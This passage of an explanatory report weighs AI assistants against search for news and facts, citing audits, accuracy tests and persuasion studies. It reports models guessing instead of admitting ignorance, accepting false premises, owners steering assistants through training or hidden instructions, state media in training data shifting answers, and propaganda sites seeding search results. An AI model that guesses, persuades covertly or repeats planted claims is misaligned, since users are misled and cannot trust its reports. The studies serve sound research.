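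Listing possible answers also raised accuracy. When the researchers asked the same questions both ways on one day in April, average accuracy was 87 per cent with the options and about 71 per cent without them. The lower figure is closer to real use, because people who ask an assistant about the news don't give it five answers to choose from. Accuracy fell less for the best systems, by about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 13 for Grok 4. However, the questions covered finer details than most people want. A reader who asks what happened at the peace talks may not mind if the assistant gets the name of the host city's mayor wrong.

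Every system did worse in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3 per cent, compared with 89 to 91 per cent in the other five languages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that even with GPT-4o mini excluded, the other five systems were wrong about 16 per cent of the time in Hindi and 5 to 8 per cent elsewhere. BBC Hindi carries more local stories, which are harder in any language, but this explains only part of the difference.

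The systems read Hindi well but had trouble finding the right report, and they often answered from an English page on the same subject. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors. One assistant found an English site that put the figure at 10 to 12 per cent, and answered 10. Suzgun and colleagues counted this as an error because the question was about the Hindi report, but the two sources disagree and either might be right. Over 70 per cent of all errors came from finding nothing useful or finding a different source, and some of the resulting answers may have been true. Even those would mislead a reader who wanted to know what her local press had reported.

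The study has no human comparison, because the researchers could not organise one in real time. Somebody who had just read the BBC's report would probably get almost every question right, since the questions came from it, while somebody who had only seen the headline would probably get few right. Relying on an assistant would therefore probably make a careful newspaper reader less accurate, but many people who avoid the news much more accurate. It is harder to say how assistants compare with ten minutes of searching, which is what most users would want to know.

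### Questions that contain a mistake

The assistants did far worse when the question contained a false detail. Suzgun and colleagues took real stories, changed one detail in each, and asked four systems 100 of the resulting questions each, in English. One story reported the Center for Progressive Reform's estimate that the White House had started or completed 53 per cent of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked for the estimate "according to the Heritage Foundation". The options now included "insufficient information to answer", which was the right choice. The researchers also recorded whether each system noticed the false detail.

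| System | Noticed the false detail | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Guessing at random among the six options would have scored 17 per cent, so GPT-5 barely did better than chance. On ordinary questions, the same four systems scored between 88 and 96 per cent.

The right-hand column probably overstates how badly the systems would do in conversation. A system that noticed the mistake but picked a wrong option might have told the user about the mistake if it were writing freely, and that would be the most useful part of its answer. A user who hears that the Heritage Foundation's figure is 53 per cent also has the right number, though the wrong source. The left-hand column is more worrying, because GPT-5 let the false detail pass 64 per cent of the time, and a user who had misremembered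 something would come away surer of it.

Half of NPR's questions also took something false for granted, yet the assistants usually objected. An important difference between the two sets of questions was whether anyone had published a correction. The bombing of the monastery was a prominent story, and people had written articles explaining that Russia was responsible, but nobody had written one explaining that the Heritage Foundation did *not* make a particular estimate. Without a published correction, an assistant has to compare the question with the original report, detail by detail, to catch a small error. NPR's test also took place five months later and let the assistants answer in their own words.

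Search might have an advantage here, because a person who types the same mistaken question into a search engine may find the article itself, with the right organisation named in the second paragraph. The study did not test whether she would notice the name.

### What happens when the assistant lacks the answer

When an assistant lacks the answer to a question, it can say so or guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures which it does with a factual recall test called AA-Omniscience. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a "hallucination rate" of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

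Of the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59 per cent when it could have admitted that it didn't have one. This rate leaves out the questions it answered correctly, so it does not mean that 59 per cent of all its answers are false.

Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first answers 59 per cent of the other 40 wrongly and declines the rest, so it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines about 16 times. The second answers only 4 per cent of them wrongly, so it gives one or two wrong answers and declines about 38 times. When they do answer, the first is right just over 70 per cent of the time and the second about 97 per cent. A user who can't check the answers can therefore rely on the second model's much more, even though both models get the same number right.

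A model with a high guessing rate can still give few false answers. Out of 100 questions, a model that gets 90 right and guesses on 59 per cent of the other 10 gives about 6 false answers. A model that gets only 30 right and guesses on 11 per cent of the other 70 gives about 8. Users need to know both how often a model is right and how often it guesses on the rest, but headlines usually give only one of these figures.

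Kalai and colleagues' explanation, that models guess because most tests reward it, fits these results well. The spread from 4 to 59 per cent among models released within months of one another suggests that developers can do a great deal about guessing. Such rates are unlikely in everyday use, because the test consists of hard questions and an assistant that can search the web will lack the answer less often.

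Guessing matters when comparing assistants with search because a failed search is usually obvious. Someone who searches for an obscure poet's birthday and finds nothing knows he has no answer. If an assistant guesses the date, he can't tell it from one the assistant found in a biography unless he checks.

### Which questions to take to an assistant

On long-debated public questions, such as whether a common vaccine is safe or whether crime is rising, the trials give no good reason to prefer either search or an assistant for accuracy. A person can reasonably use whichever is quicker. She should be more careful with an assistant that can't search the web, since crime figures change every year.

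An assistant is a sensible first place to check a startling story online, especially for someone who would otherwise click on whatever came up. They will probably do better to ask whether the event happened than why it happened, because asking why assumes that it did. If the reply is muddled, they should treat the story as unconfirmed. The evidence for this advice is thinner when a story is only an hour old, because it may not have been debunked yet.

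When an official body has already published the answer to a question, the best alternative to an assistant is that official source, which is much better than a page of search results. For example, a voter who goes straight to the state's official election website gets the deadline from the people who set it. States United's *AI and Elections* found that AI answers to voters' practical questions had become more accurate but were often incomplete. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39 per cent of its responses, and Google's AI in 56 per cent.

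The woman with the tablets is in the same position as the voter. Her question is recent and depends on an exact detail, like the questions in the news audit, and if she has misremembered the manufacturer's name, it also contains a mistake. The regulator's page lists the batch numbers, so it is a better source than even an assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time about such things, and a link to it is the most useful thing to ask the assistant for. If she is on the bus and would otherwise rely on the post and her cousin, the assistant's answer is a clear improvement, and she can check the page when she gets home.

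A local newspaper, if one exists, is the better source for local news in a language with little online coverage. For an obscure fact that no obvious page contains, which assistant someone uses matters more than whether they use an assistant or a search engine. A man who wonders when his street got its name may realistically have to choose between asking an assistant and not knowing. An answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right is enough to satisfy his curiosity, but he should check the town archive before having the date carved on a plaque.

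## Do assistants get worse when the web gets worse, or when someone steers them?

Accuracy tests measure how assistants perform on the web as it was in a particular month. If forgers post 20 fake notices about the woman's tablets tomorrow, she and her assistant may both find them when they search, and both may be misled. Someone who turns to an assistant because she distrusts what she finds online is therefore still vulnerable to the same forgeries, unless the assistant is better than she is at telling good pages from bad.

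People can also change an assistant's answers without changing the web. A developer can train it to favour certain conclusions, and a government can order the developer to do so. The woman's own searches would then be as good as before, and she might discover the problem if she still searched for herself.

### What the models learned from

Assistants take in some bad material during training. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched two public collections of web text researchers use to train language models, and found 118 million articles by state media. They count any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, so the total includes the BBC, whose editors are independent, as well as Russia's RT. Of the English articles they found, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent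 in 2025.

This rise reflects mostly a disappearance of independent journalism rather than a flood of propaganda. State media of all kinds made up only 0.36 per cent of the English pages in 2013 and 0.19 per cent in 2025. Controlled outlets therefore went from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent of all pages, while independent ones fell from 0.22 to about 0.01 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change since late 2024 to independent publishers blocking crawlers, the programs that copy web pages. Commercial developers may have licensed some of the missing journalism. The result also depends a little on how outlets are classified, and using the labels of 2022 instead of 2025 gives a rise from 33 to 82 per cent.

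A training collection can contain very little propaganda overall but a lot on one subject or in one language. Of the Uyghur pages that Li and colleagues examined, 17.8 per cent come from state media and more than half come from controlled outlets. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports that 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in another training collection matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The share was as high as 24 per cent among documents that mention political leaders or institutions.

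Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such material by giving an open model, Llama 2, extra training on it. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80 per cent of the time in Chinese. Llama 2 is small and old, and extra training at the end may have more influence than the same documents scattered through a much larger set of training data. But the experiment shows that such material can change a model's answers without anybody at the developer intending it.

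### What assistants find when they search

Retrieval lets bad pages reach an assistant's answers within hours of being posted. The best-known evidence comes from NewsGuard, which regularly asks the leading assistants about false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten assistants repeated the false claim in 18 per cent of their answers in August 2024 and in 35 per cent a year later. Over the same year, the assistants gained web search and stopped declining questions. But the share of attempts that ended in either a falsehood or a refusal fell from 49 to 35 per cent, according to a NewsGuard press release (2025).

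| Response to a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked it | 51% | 65% |

The assistants debunked more false claims than before but also repeated more. Whether that is an improvement depends on how useful a refusal is compared with a right or wrong answer. When the assistants gave an answer in 2024, it was right about 74 per cent of the time (51 out of 69), compared with 65 per cent in 2025. If they handled the other questions as they had before, the answers that replaced refusals were wrong slightly more often than right (17 to 14). People who believe whatever they read would have been better off with many of the refusals.

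NewsGuard blames the rise on assistants searching a polluted web and treating unreliable pages as credible. That is plausible, but assistants began searching the web and stopped refusing questions at the same time, so the figures can't separate the effects of the two changes. Answering every question would probably have led to more mistakes even without search. Suzgun and colleagues also found that assistants did much worse on ordinary news questions when search was switched off.

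By January 2026 the rate had fallen to just over 28 per cent, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). But that round used only ten false claims, so a single claim that every assistant got wrong every time would add ten points. A drop of this size may only reflect which claims were in the news that month.

The rates also overstate the risk to ordinary users. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard draws its questions from a catalogue of provably false claims. It words some neutrally, some as if the claim were true, and some as requests for help spreading it. The woman with the tablets asks only the first two kinds, and most of her questions are about things propagandists haven't lied about.

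### Where only unreliable pages exist

Much of the worry about deliberate pollution concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produce nothing original. The sites seem intended for hardly any human readers, so some researchers suspect that the network exists to get its stories into AI systems, a tactic they call grooming. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that assistants repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their answers.

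*LLMs grooming or data voids?* found a much lower rate a month later. It tested four assistants on 13 questions, asking each question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The assistants cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, but only four of these used the site to support a falsehood. About a third of the rest presented the site as one side of conflicting reports, which gave it more credibility than it deserves.

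Nearly all the citations came up on very narrow questions, such as those about particular biological laboratories, where the details appeared in Pravda stories but not in the mainstream press. The authors therefore blame data voids, which are subjects with little reliable material. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. But their own test had only 13 questions, so a few changes to the list could easily have doubled or halved the 5 per cent.

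It may not matter much to a user whether a propagandist targeted the assistant or the assistant found no better source. The easiest way to groom an assistant is also to publish on subjects that reliable sources barely cover, since nobody can outnumber the world's newspapers on a subject they all cover. Lawfare reports that when NewsGuard asked assistants about the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, all but the Chinese DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

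Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. But publishing a fact-check doesn't guarantee better answers. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after the charity wrote about them.

The assistant's reliability therefore depends heavily on how many reliable sources have covered a question, and the user often has some idea of that. A recall of a famous painkiller will be widely reported, but if a small manufacturer recalls two batches, the notice may appear only on the regulator's page, and a few forged notices would outnumber it.

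### How assistants weigh their sources

It wouldn't matter that the regulator's page is outnumbered if an assistant gave it the weight it deserves. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models weight sources this way. They asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, for numbers such as Angola's ratio of pupils to teachers in 1984. They then told the model that a named news site had given a figure, usually a wrong one, and asked for its answer again. The 132 sites varied in reliability and popularity.

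A model should change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one, but the models did so only 51 or 52 per cent of the time, barely above chance. A site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. When a model changed a wrong first answer, it moved away from the truth slightly more often than toward it.

Some of this may not be a flaw, because a model with high confidence in a figure should ignore a wrong one whoever reports it. Newer and larger models were better at this. GPT-5 kept 92 per cent of its correct answers when given a conflicting claim, compared with 58 per cent for GPT-3.5. But the newer and larger models were no better at distinguishing between sources, an ability users need when the model hasn't already learned the answer, as with last week's recall.

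When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site before answering, the ratings agreed moderately well with professional ones, but a site's reliability still had very little influence on the answers. The correlation between reliability and how much the models' answers changed rose from about 0.03 to 0.09, where 1 would be perfect. Asking an assistant to assess its sources first takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but it won't be enough to make a credulous assistant careful.

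The experiment also left out the search step, which protects real users. An assistant with web search sees only the pages its search returns, and search companies have spent decades pushing bad pages down. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants (2025)* examined nearly 29,000 sources cited by four assistants and found that most were highly credible. It found around 130 disinformation sources on the Russia–Ukraine war, about three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. Search may do much of the sorting that the model does badly. If so, the protection is weakest in a data void, where the search has nothing good to return.

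Giving a model better documents helps a great deal. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 political claims on the six-point scale used by the American fact-checker PolitiFact, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of the six ratings equal weight. From memory alone, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that built-in reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's rarely found useful pages, even though PolitiFact's articles were online.

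DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. Scores rose by 233 per cent on average, and the best set-up reached 0.90. However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could score well by finding the right summary and copying the verdict. The result shows that models can pass on a good source's conclusion when given that source, but it doesn't show that they judge evidence well. Passing on the conclusion is all the woman needs from an assistant that has the regulator's notice. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may search better. But they can only find a fact-check if somebody has written it, and most claims never get one.

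### Asking a second assistant

A natural precaution is to ask two assistants the same question and believe the answer if they agree. How much this helps depends on why the assistants make mistakes.

Suppose two assistants each answer 90 per cent of yes/no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. In 100 questions, they will on average both be right 81 times and both be wrong once, so when they agree, they are right 81 times out of 82, or 98.8 per cent. Now suppose that six of each assistant's ten errors come from forged pages that both find, and that the remaining four are its own mistakes, on questions the other assistant gets right. The second assistant then errs in 60 per cent of the cases where the first does.

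| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Shared forged pages |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 86 |
| One right, one wrong | 18 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 6 |
| Accuracy when they agree | 98.8% | 93.5% |

When the assistants share sources, they agree more often, which may make them seem more trustworthy, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. The second assistant exposes only four of the first one's ten errors, while an independent one would expose nine.

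The 60 per cent is an assumption, and the real overlap will vary with the subject. Some evidence suggests that it isn't small. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports that several assistants supported false claims in response to the same questions, and describes this as unlikely if each had been inventing things on its own. Models that have learned the same popular myth will also repeat it without searching.

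A much less accurate source can be as good a check if it is independent. In the example, agreement with a person who is right only 62 per cent of the time would raise the first assistant's accuracy to about 93.6 per cent, if his mistakes were unrelated to the assistant's. The woman's cousin isn't a suitable check, since he probably read the same post. A pharmacist who received the recall by letter from the manufacturer would be a very good one, because no forged web page could have misled both her and the assistant.

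### When governments shape the answers

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese law requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models. Lin and Blachez (2026) report the effect on users in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*. In a NewsGuard audit, seven Chinese assistants failed to debunk false claims that favour China 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese assistants often declined to answer.

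A refusal is a fairly harmless form of censorship, because the user knows she hasn't got an answer and can look elsewhere. An answer that changes the subject is harder to recognise. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that DeepSeek, when asked about the Chinese government's past failings in public health, replied that it was important to focus on "positive achievements and continuous improvements". Someone asking whether a Chinese regulator had ever missed a dangerous batch of medicine might take a reply like that for a no.

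Hume told his readers to ask what interest a witness has in the matter. A user who knows a developer must follow censorship rules has good reason to doubt that developer's assistant about Chinese politics, but no particular reason to doubt it about boiler repairs. She can apply Hume's advice only if she knows which model she is using. Lin and Blachez note that businesses outside China are adopting Chinese models because they are cheaper, and a customer using a shop's help chat may not know which model it runs on.

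Governments can also influence models built by companies they don't control. Waight and colleagues asked commercial models about China's leaders and institutions in both Chinese and English, and had nine people compare the answers without knowing which language each came from. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. Across 37 countries with a dominant language of their own, answers in that language favoured the government more where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern for the newer GPT-5.5 across 38 countries.

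Waight and colleagues say that the comparison between countries shows only a correlation. People who write in Turkmen may praise their government out of fear, even without the influence of state newspapers. The experiment with Llama 2 makes state media a likely part of the cause. A favourable answer may also be true. If an assistant praises a country's health service in one language and criticises it in another, at least one answer depends on something other than the facts, but the difference doesn't show which.

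How well assistants handle plain factual claims also depends on the language. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, audited ten assistants in seven languages and found that in Russian and Chinese they repeated a false claim or gave no answer more than half the time. Most accuracy tests, including NPR's comparison of assistants with search engines, use English, so their results may not apply to a reader in Minsk. If she also reads English, she can ask about her government in both languages and compare the answers.

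Retrieval can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues gave models articles from one country's state media and then asked about disputed territories. The answers shifted toward that country's claims, most of all when the articles came from the English-language outlets it runs for foreign readers. English speakers can therefore be influenced even if they never read the domestic press.

### When an owner wants to persuade

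A developer can steer its assistant much more precisely than a foreign government can, by training it further or by adding instructions the user never sees. An assistant's answers can also be slanted without anyone intending it. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* finds that a model's region of origin influences its answers through the choice of training data, the languages it supports and the rules for moderating its output.

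The largest study of deliberate steering, "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" (Science, December 2025), tested how far conversations with AI systems changed the political attitudes of nearly 77,000 people in the UK. According to the University of Oxford's summary, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, further training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive and instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive, while model size had only a modest effect. A small, freely available model could become as persuasive as a huge commercial one, so smaller companies could afford this kind of persuasion too.

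The most persuasive systems filled their replies with checkable claims, and the more persuasive a system was, the less accurate its claims tended to be. This gives users some protection, because a company that trained its assistant to win arguments would probably also make it less accurate, and outsiders might notice. But the trade-off is only a tendency, and a patient owner could avoid it. If a drug manufacturer paid for an assistant to play down recalls, the assistant could mention in every answer how rarely the fault had hurt anybody. Each sentence might be true, so the assistant could still pass a test of accuracy.

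These results look worse than those of the British trial, in which Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to persuade people and found no detectable effect on the accuracy of the participants' beliefs. But the two studies measured different things. A person can change her opinion of a housing policy a great deal without changing what she believes about house prices. The Science study also relied on people who had agreed to take part, and it notes that fewer people may be willing to spend time and effort arguing with a machine about politics at home.

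### Rules, audits and warnings

Some developers publish rules for how their assistants should handle facts. OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted by NPR, directs the assistant to focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources". Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed or when a source has a particular viewpoint. Such commitments are useful because outsiders can compare them with what the assistant does, and a company that secretly favoured an advertiser would be breaking a public promise. But these commitments describe aims, and assistants can fall short of them. In the same test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a false story than in those where it succeeded. A model that can barely tell which sources are reliable will also find it hard to follow a rule that favours them.

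Outside audits test performance directly, although only on the questions the auditor thinks to ask. Publishing those questions lets other researchers check the work, but it also lets developers fix only those particular answers. After NPR showed Microsoft the searches where its summaries had failed, those searches stopped producing summaries. That is a sensible repair for 30 questions, but it is little evidence of how the system will handle the next false story. Auditors can also have a financial stake in the problem they measure. NewsGuard, for example, earns money by supplying data for fine-tuning AI models and restricting their output. This doesn't justify dismissing its figures, but it is a reason to want audits from other organizations too.

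Warning users may help protect them against AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short notice that AI systems can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present one side selectively. Attitudes moved by about 8 points out of 100 without a warning, and the warnings cut this by 48 per cent. The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. Also telling participants which side the model would argue made no detectable further difference.

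Halving a manipulative assistant's influence with a few sentences of warning is a good result, but such warnings also risk making people resist true claims. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and instructed it to change their minds truthfully. Without a warning, 34 per cent abandoned the belief. Among those who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, 22 per cent did, and the average change in belief was 28 per cent smaller. The warned participants also wrote more and argued more.

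These two results give a rough idea of when a warning is worthwhile. Suppose it cuts the effect of manipulative conversations by 48 per cent and of honest ones by 28 per cent, and that both kinds would change minds equally without it. The warning then prevents more harm than it causes only if at least 37 per cent of conversations are manipulative, and an assistant that manipulated people so often would be terrible. But a message about party bias is unusually provocative, and a plainer notice may do much less harm. When Costello and colleagues told people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory, the AI persuaded them about as well as it did without the notice. Orchinik and Rand haven't tested their notice on factual beliefs, so it isn't clear whether it would make the woman with the tablets doubt a false answer about her recall, a true one, or both.

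## Can users tell when an answer is wrong, and when is checking worth it?

A warning that assistants make mistakes helps the woman with the tablets only if she can tell which answers to doubt. She can look for signs that an answer is wrong, either in the answer itself or in what she knows about the assistant, or she can check it against something else. Looking for signs takes little effort, but most of them are weak. Checking takes time, and a bad check can lead her to reject a right answer.

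### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in experts blind, since the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that a layperson may have her own reasons to think one expert's reasons are better than the other's. She can consider each expert's arguments, support among other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track record. A user can look for the same five kinds of evidence about an assistant, but some are much weaker for assistants than for people.

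Arguments help most when the novice can assess them herself. If an assistant explains that the recall covers tablets made in March, the woman can check the date on her box, but she can't judge an explanation about how a solvent reacts. Goldman thought that a novice who can't follow the arguments may still learn something by watching a debate, because an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who never does. He considered quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign, since a well-coached witness can produce them too. An assistant replies quickly and smoothly about everything, so its fluency is no sign of knowledge. It can also produce a plausible answer to most objections, or concede them.

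Users can easily find a second source that agrees with an assistant, but it is hard to tell how much that agreement supports the claim. Copied posts add nothing to the original. Goldman used probability theory to show that even a source that doesn't copy everything adds support only if it is more likely to agree with the first source when that source is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a website repeats 80 per cent of an assistant's claims about recalls, true and false alike. Its agreement is no evidence that a claim is true, even though it leaves some claims out. If its editor checks the claims and repeats 80 per cent of the true ones but only 20 per cent of the false ones, its agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four. An assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time would then be right about 97 per cent of the time when the website agreed. But users seldom know how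 a web page came to be written, and two assistants that agree may have drawn on the same forgery.

Goldman treated credentials as a kind of agreement, because the people who award a degree vouch for what the graduate knows. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is a score on an independent test. Anyone can look up these scores, but they are averages over other people's questions, and often apply to a version the developer has since replaced. A high score on medical exam questions is weak evidence that an assistant can find a recall announced last Tuesday.

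Goldman says an expert's interests are often among the easiest things for a novice to discover. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A user can find out who owns an assistant, but usually not what instructions the owner has given it. Goldman thought a bias shared by a whole field was much harder for outsiders to detect. Assistants' habit of agreeing with the user may be such a bias, since comparing assistants won't reveal it if they all have it.

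People who notice a chatbot's bias don't always allow for it when judging its answers. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans checked political headlines with chatbots that drew on either left-leaning or right-leaning news sites. Most participants recognised the slant, and when they could choose a chatbot, 89 per cent of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64 per cent of conservatives the right-leaning one. But the slant made little difference to how far a chatbot's verdict changed their trust in a headline. This served them well, because both chatbots labelled between 80 and 91 per cent of headlines correctly. The researchers had also told both to consult fact-checking sites where possible.

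Goldman thought an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence, but how can she judge past answers to questions she couldn't have answered herself? His solution is that many answers become easy to check later. Only someone who knows astronomy can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anybody standing there on the day can see whether it happens. Users of AI assistants often get this kind of evidence, such as when the suggested fix starts the boiler or the shop is open at the time the assistant gave.

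Showing that errors are rare takes a lot of such evidence. After 20 right answers in a row, a user still can't rule out an error rate of 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To rule out a rate of 5 per cent, she would need about 59 right answers in a row. Mistakes she never discovers are also missing from her record, and a wrong answer about the tablets could be one of them. An ordinary user can therefore build a useful record on everyday practical questions, but for recalls she has to make a deliberate effort to check.

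### Confident wording and a friendly manner

If assistants' wording were well calibrated, users could check only the hedged answers. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested three models from 2024 on almost 7,500 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They prompted each model to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure" in its answers. When GPT-4o used the strongest wording, it was wrong 15 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 11 per cent in English to 18 per cent in Mandarin. With equally strong wording, the two Llama 3.1 models were wrong 39 and 49 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's confident answers were at least slightly more accurate than its hedged ones, but the Llama models' were not, so their wording didn't help users tell which answers were more likely to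 be right.

The researchers then gave bilingual participants hard geography questions and showed them only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants could rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on confidently worded replies about 65 per cent of the time, ranging from 55 per cent in French to 79 per cent in Japanese. The models hedged more in Japanese, but participants took Japanese hedges less seriously, so the extra hedging brought no benefit.

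The paper's figures don't quite establish its title's claim that people overrely on these models. If GPT-4o's confident answers are right 85 per cent of the time, relying on all of them might be sensible, depending on how serious a mistake would be. A more troubling result is that people relied even more on plain answers, with no expression of confidence. Models seldom express confidence unless prompted, so users normally see plain answers and have no cue to tell a guess from a fact. People did generally rely less on hedged answers, so they would benefit if models hedged in the right places.

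A chatty manner can also make false answers more believable. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people thought they were helping to test a health assistant. Each participant sent it a question from a list and got a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants found the answers more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

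Some participants also saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, which was optional for some and required for others. The icon alone didn't reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, and nearly half of those who had a choice pressed it. But every answer in the experiment was false, so a tool that made people distrust all answers would have looked just as successful. To know whether the button helps people tell true answers from false ones, we would also need to know how it affects trust in true answers.

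### Sources on the screen

A list of sources should be a better guide than tone, if people look at it. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 Americans used an AI search assistant to write a short essay on a disputed question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. One group saw no sources. The others saw them in a list that opened with a click, on cards that popped up over a citation, in a list below the answer, or in a sidebar next to it.

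People who had the sources in full view, below the answer or in the sidebar, moved their pointer over them about 25 times each, compared with four or five times in the other two layouts. Some of this was probably accidental, since a column of cards is hard to avoid with a mouse. In every layout, people clicked on fewer than one source on average. The pop-up cards led to the fewest clicks, perhaps because people felt the preview was enough.

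The sidebar also seemed to make people agree more with the claims they were researching, but this was one of a dozen comparisons of the layouts' effects on attitudes and learning, so it could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, a column of sources can persuade people who never open them, and a user should not take its presence as evidence that the answer is right.

People look at evidence much more when it is close at hand and their task is to assess a claim. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to consider eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI system gave a verdict on each claim and a percentage for its certainty. Without leaving the page, participants could open the two documents it had used. Sixty-four per cent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that Warren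 and colleagues cite, between 10 and 28 per cent of people followed links to outside pages. The ease of opening the documents must explain part of the difference. But the participants, unlike the woman on the bus, were also being paid to assess claims, with up to five minutes for each.

Written explanations partly replaced reading the documents. Among people who saw only the verdict and the percentage, 83 per cent opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who also got an explanation. The explanations did not detectably change how often people accepted the verdict.

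Overall, participants accepted the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong, so they could partly tell the difference. The researchers had removed the names of the documents' sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable, which a forger could exploit. The AI system had worked from the same two documents as the participants, so reading them could show that it had misread something, but not that it had missed a better source.

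### How many people click, and how many notice mistakes

In the Digital News Report 2026, only 4 per cent of people regularly click through to the original sources of AI-generated news. The report's co-author Amy Ross Arguedas explains in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that this is a share of all respondents in 27 markets, most of whom don't get news from chatbots. The summary at the top of The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* contrasts the figure with chatbot users' trust in AI-generated news, so a reader would naturally assume that it describes chatbot users too and think them more careless than they are.

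Among people who use chatbots for news, 42 per cent say they always or often click through, according to Press Gazette, ranging from 26 per cent in Denmark to 56 per cent in South Korea. About 10 per cent of people use chatbots for news each week, so those who regularly click through make up roughly 4 per cent of all respondents. The equivalent shares for search engines (19 per cent) and social media (17 per cent) are higher largely because more people use them, so they aren't evidence that those users are more careful.

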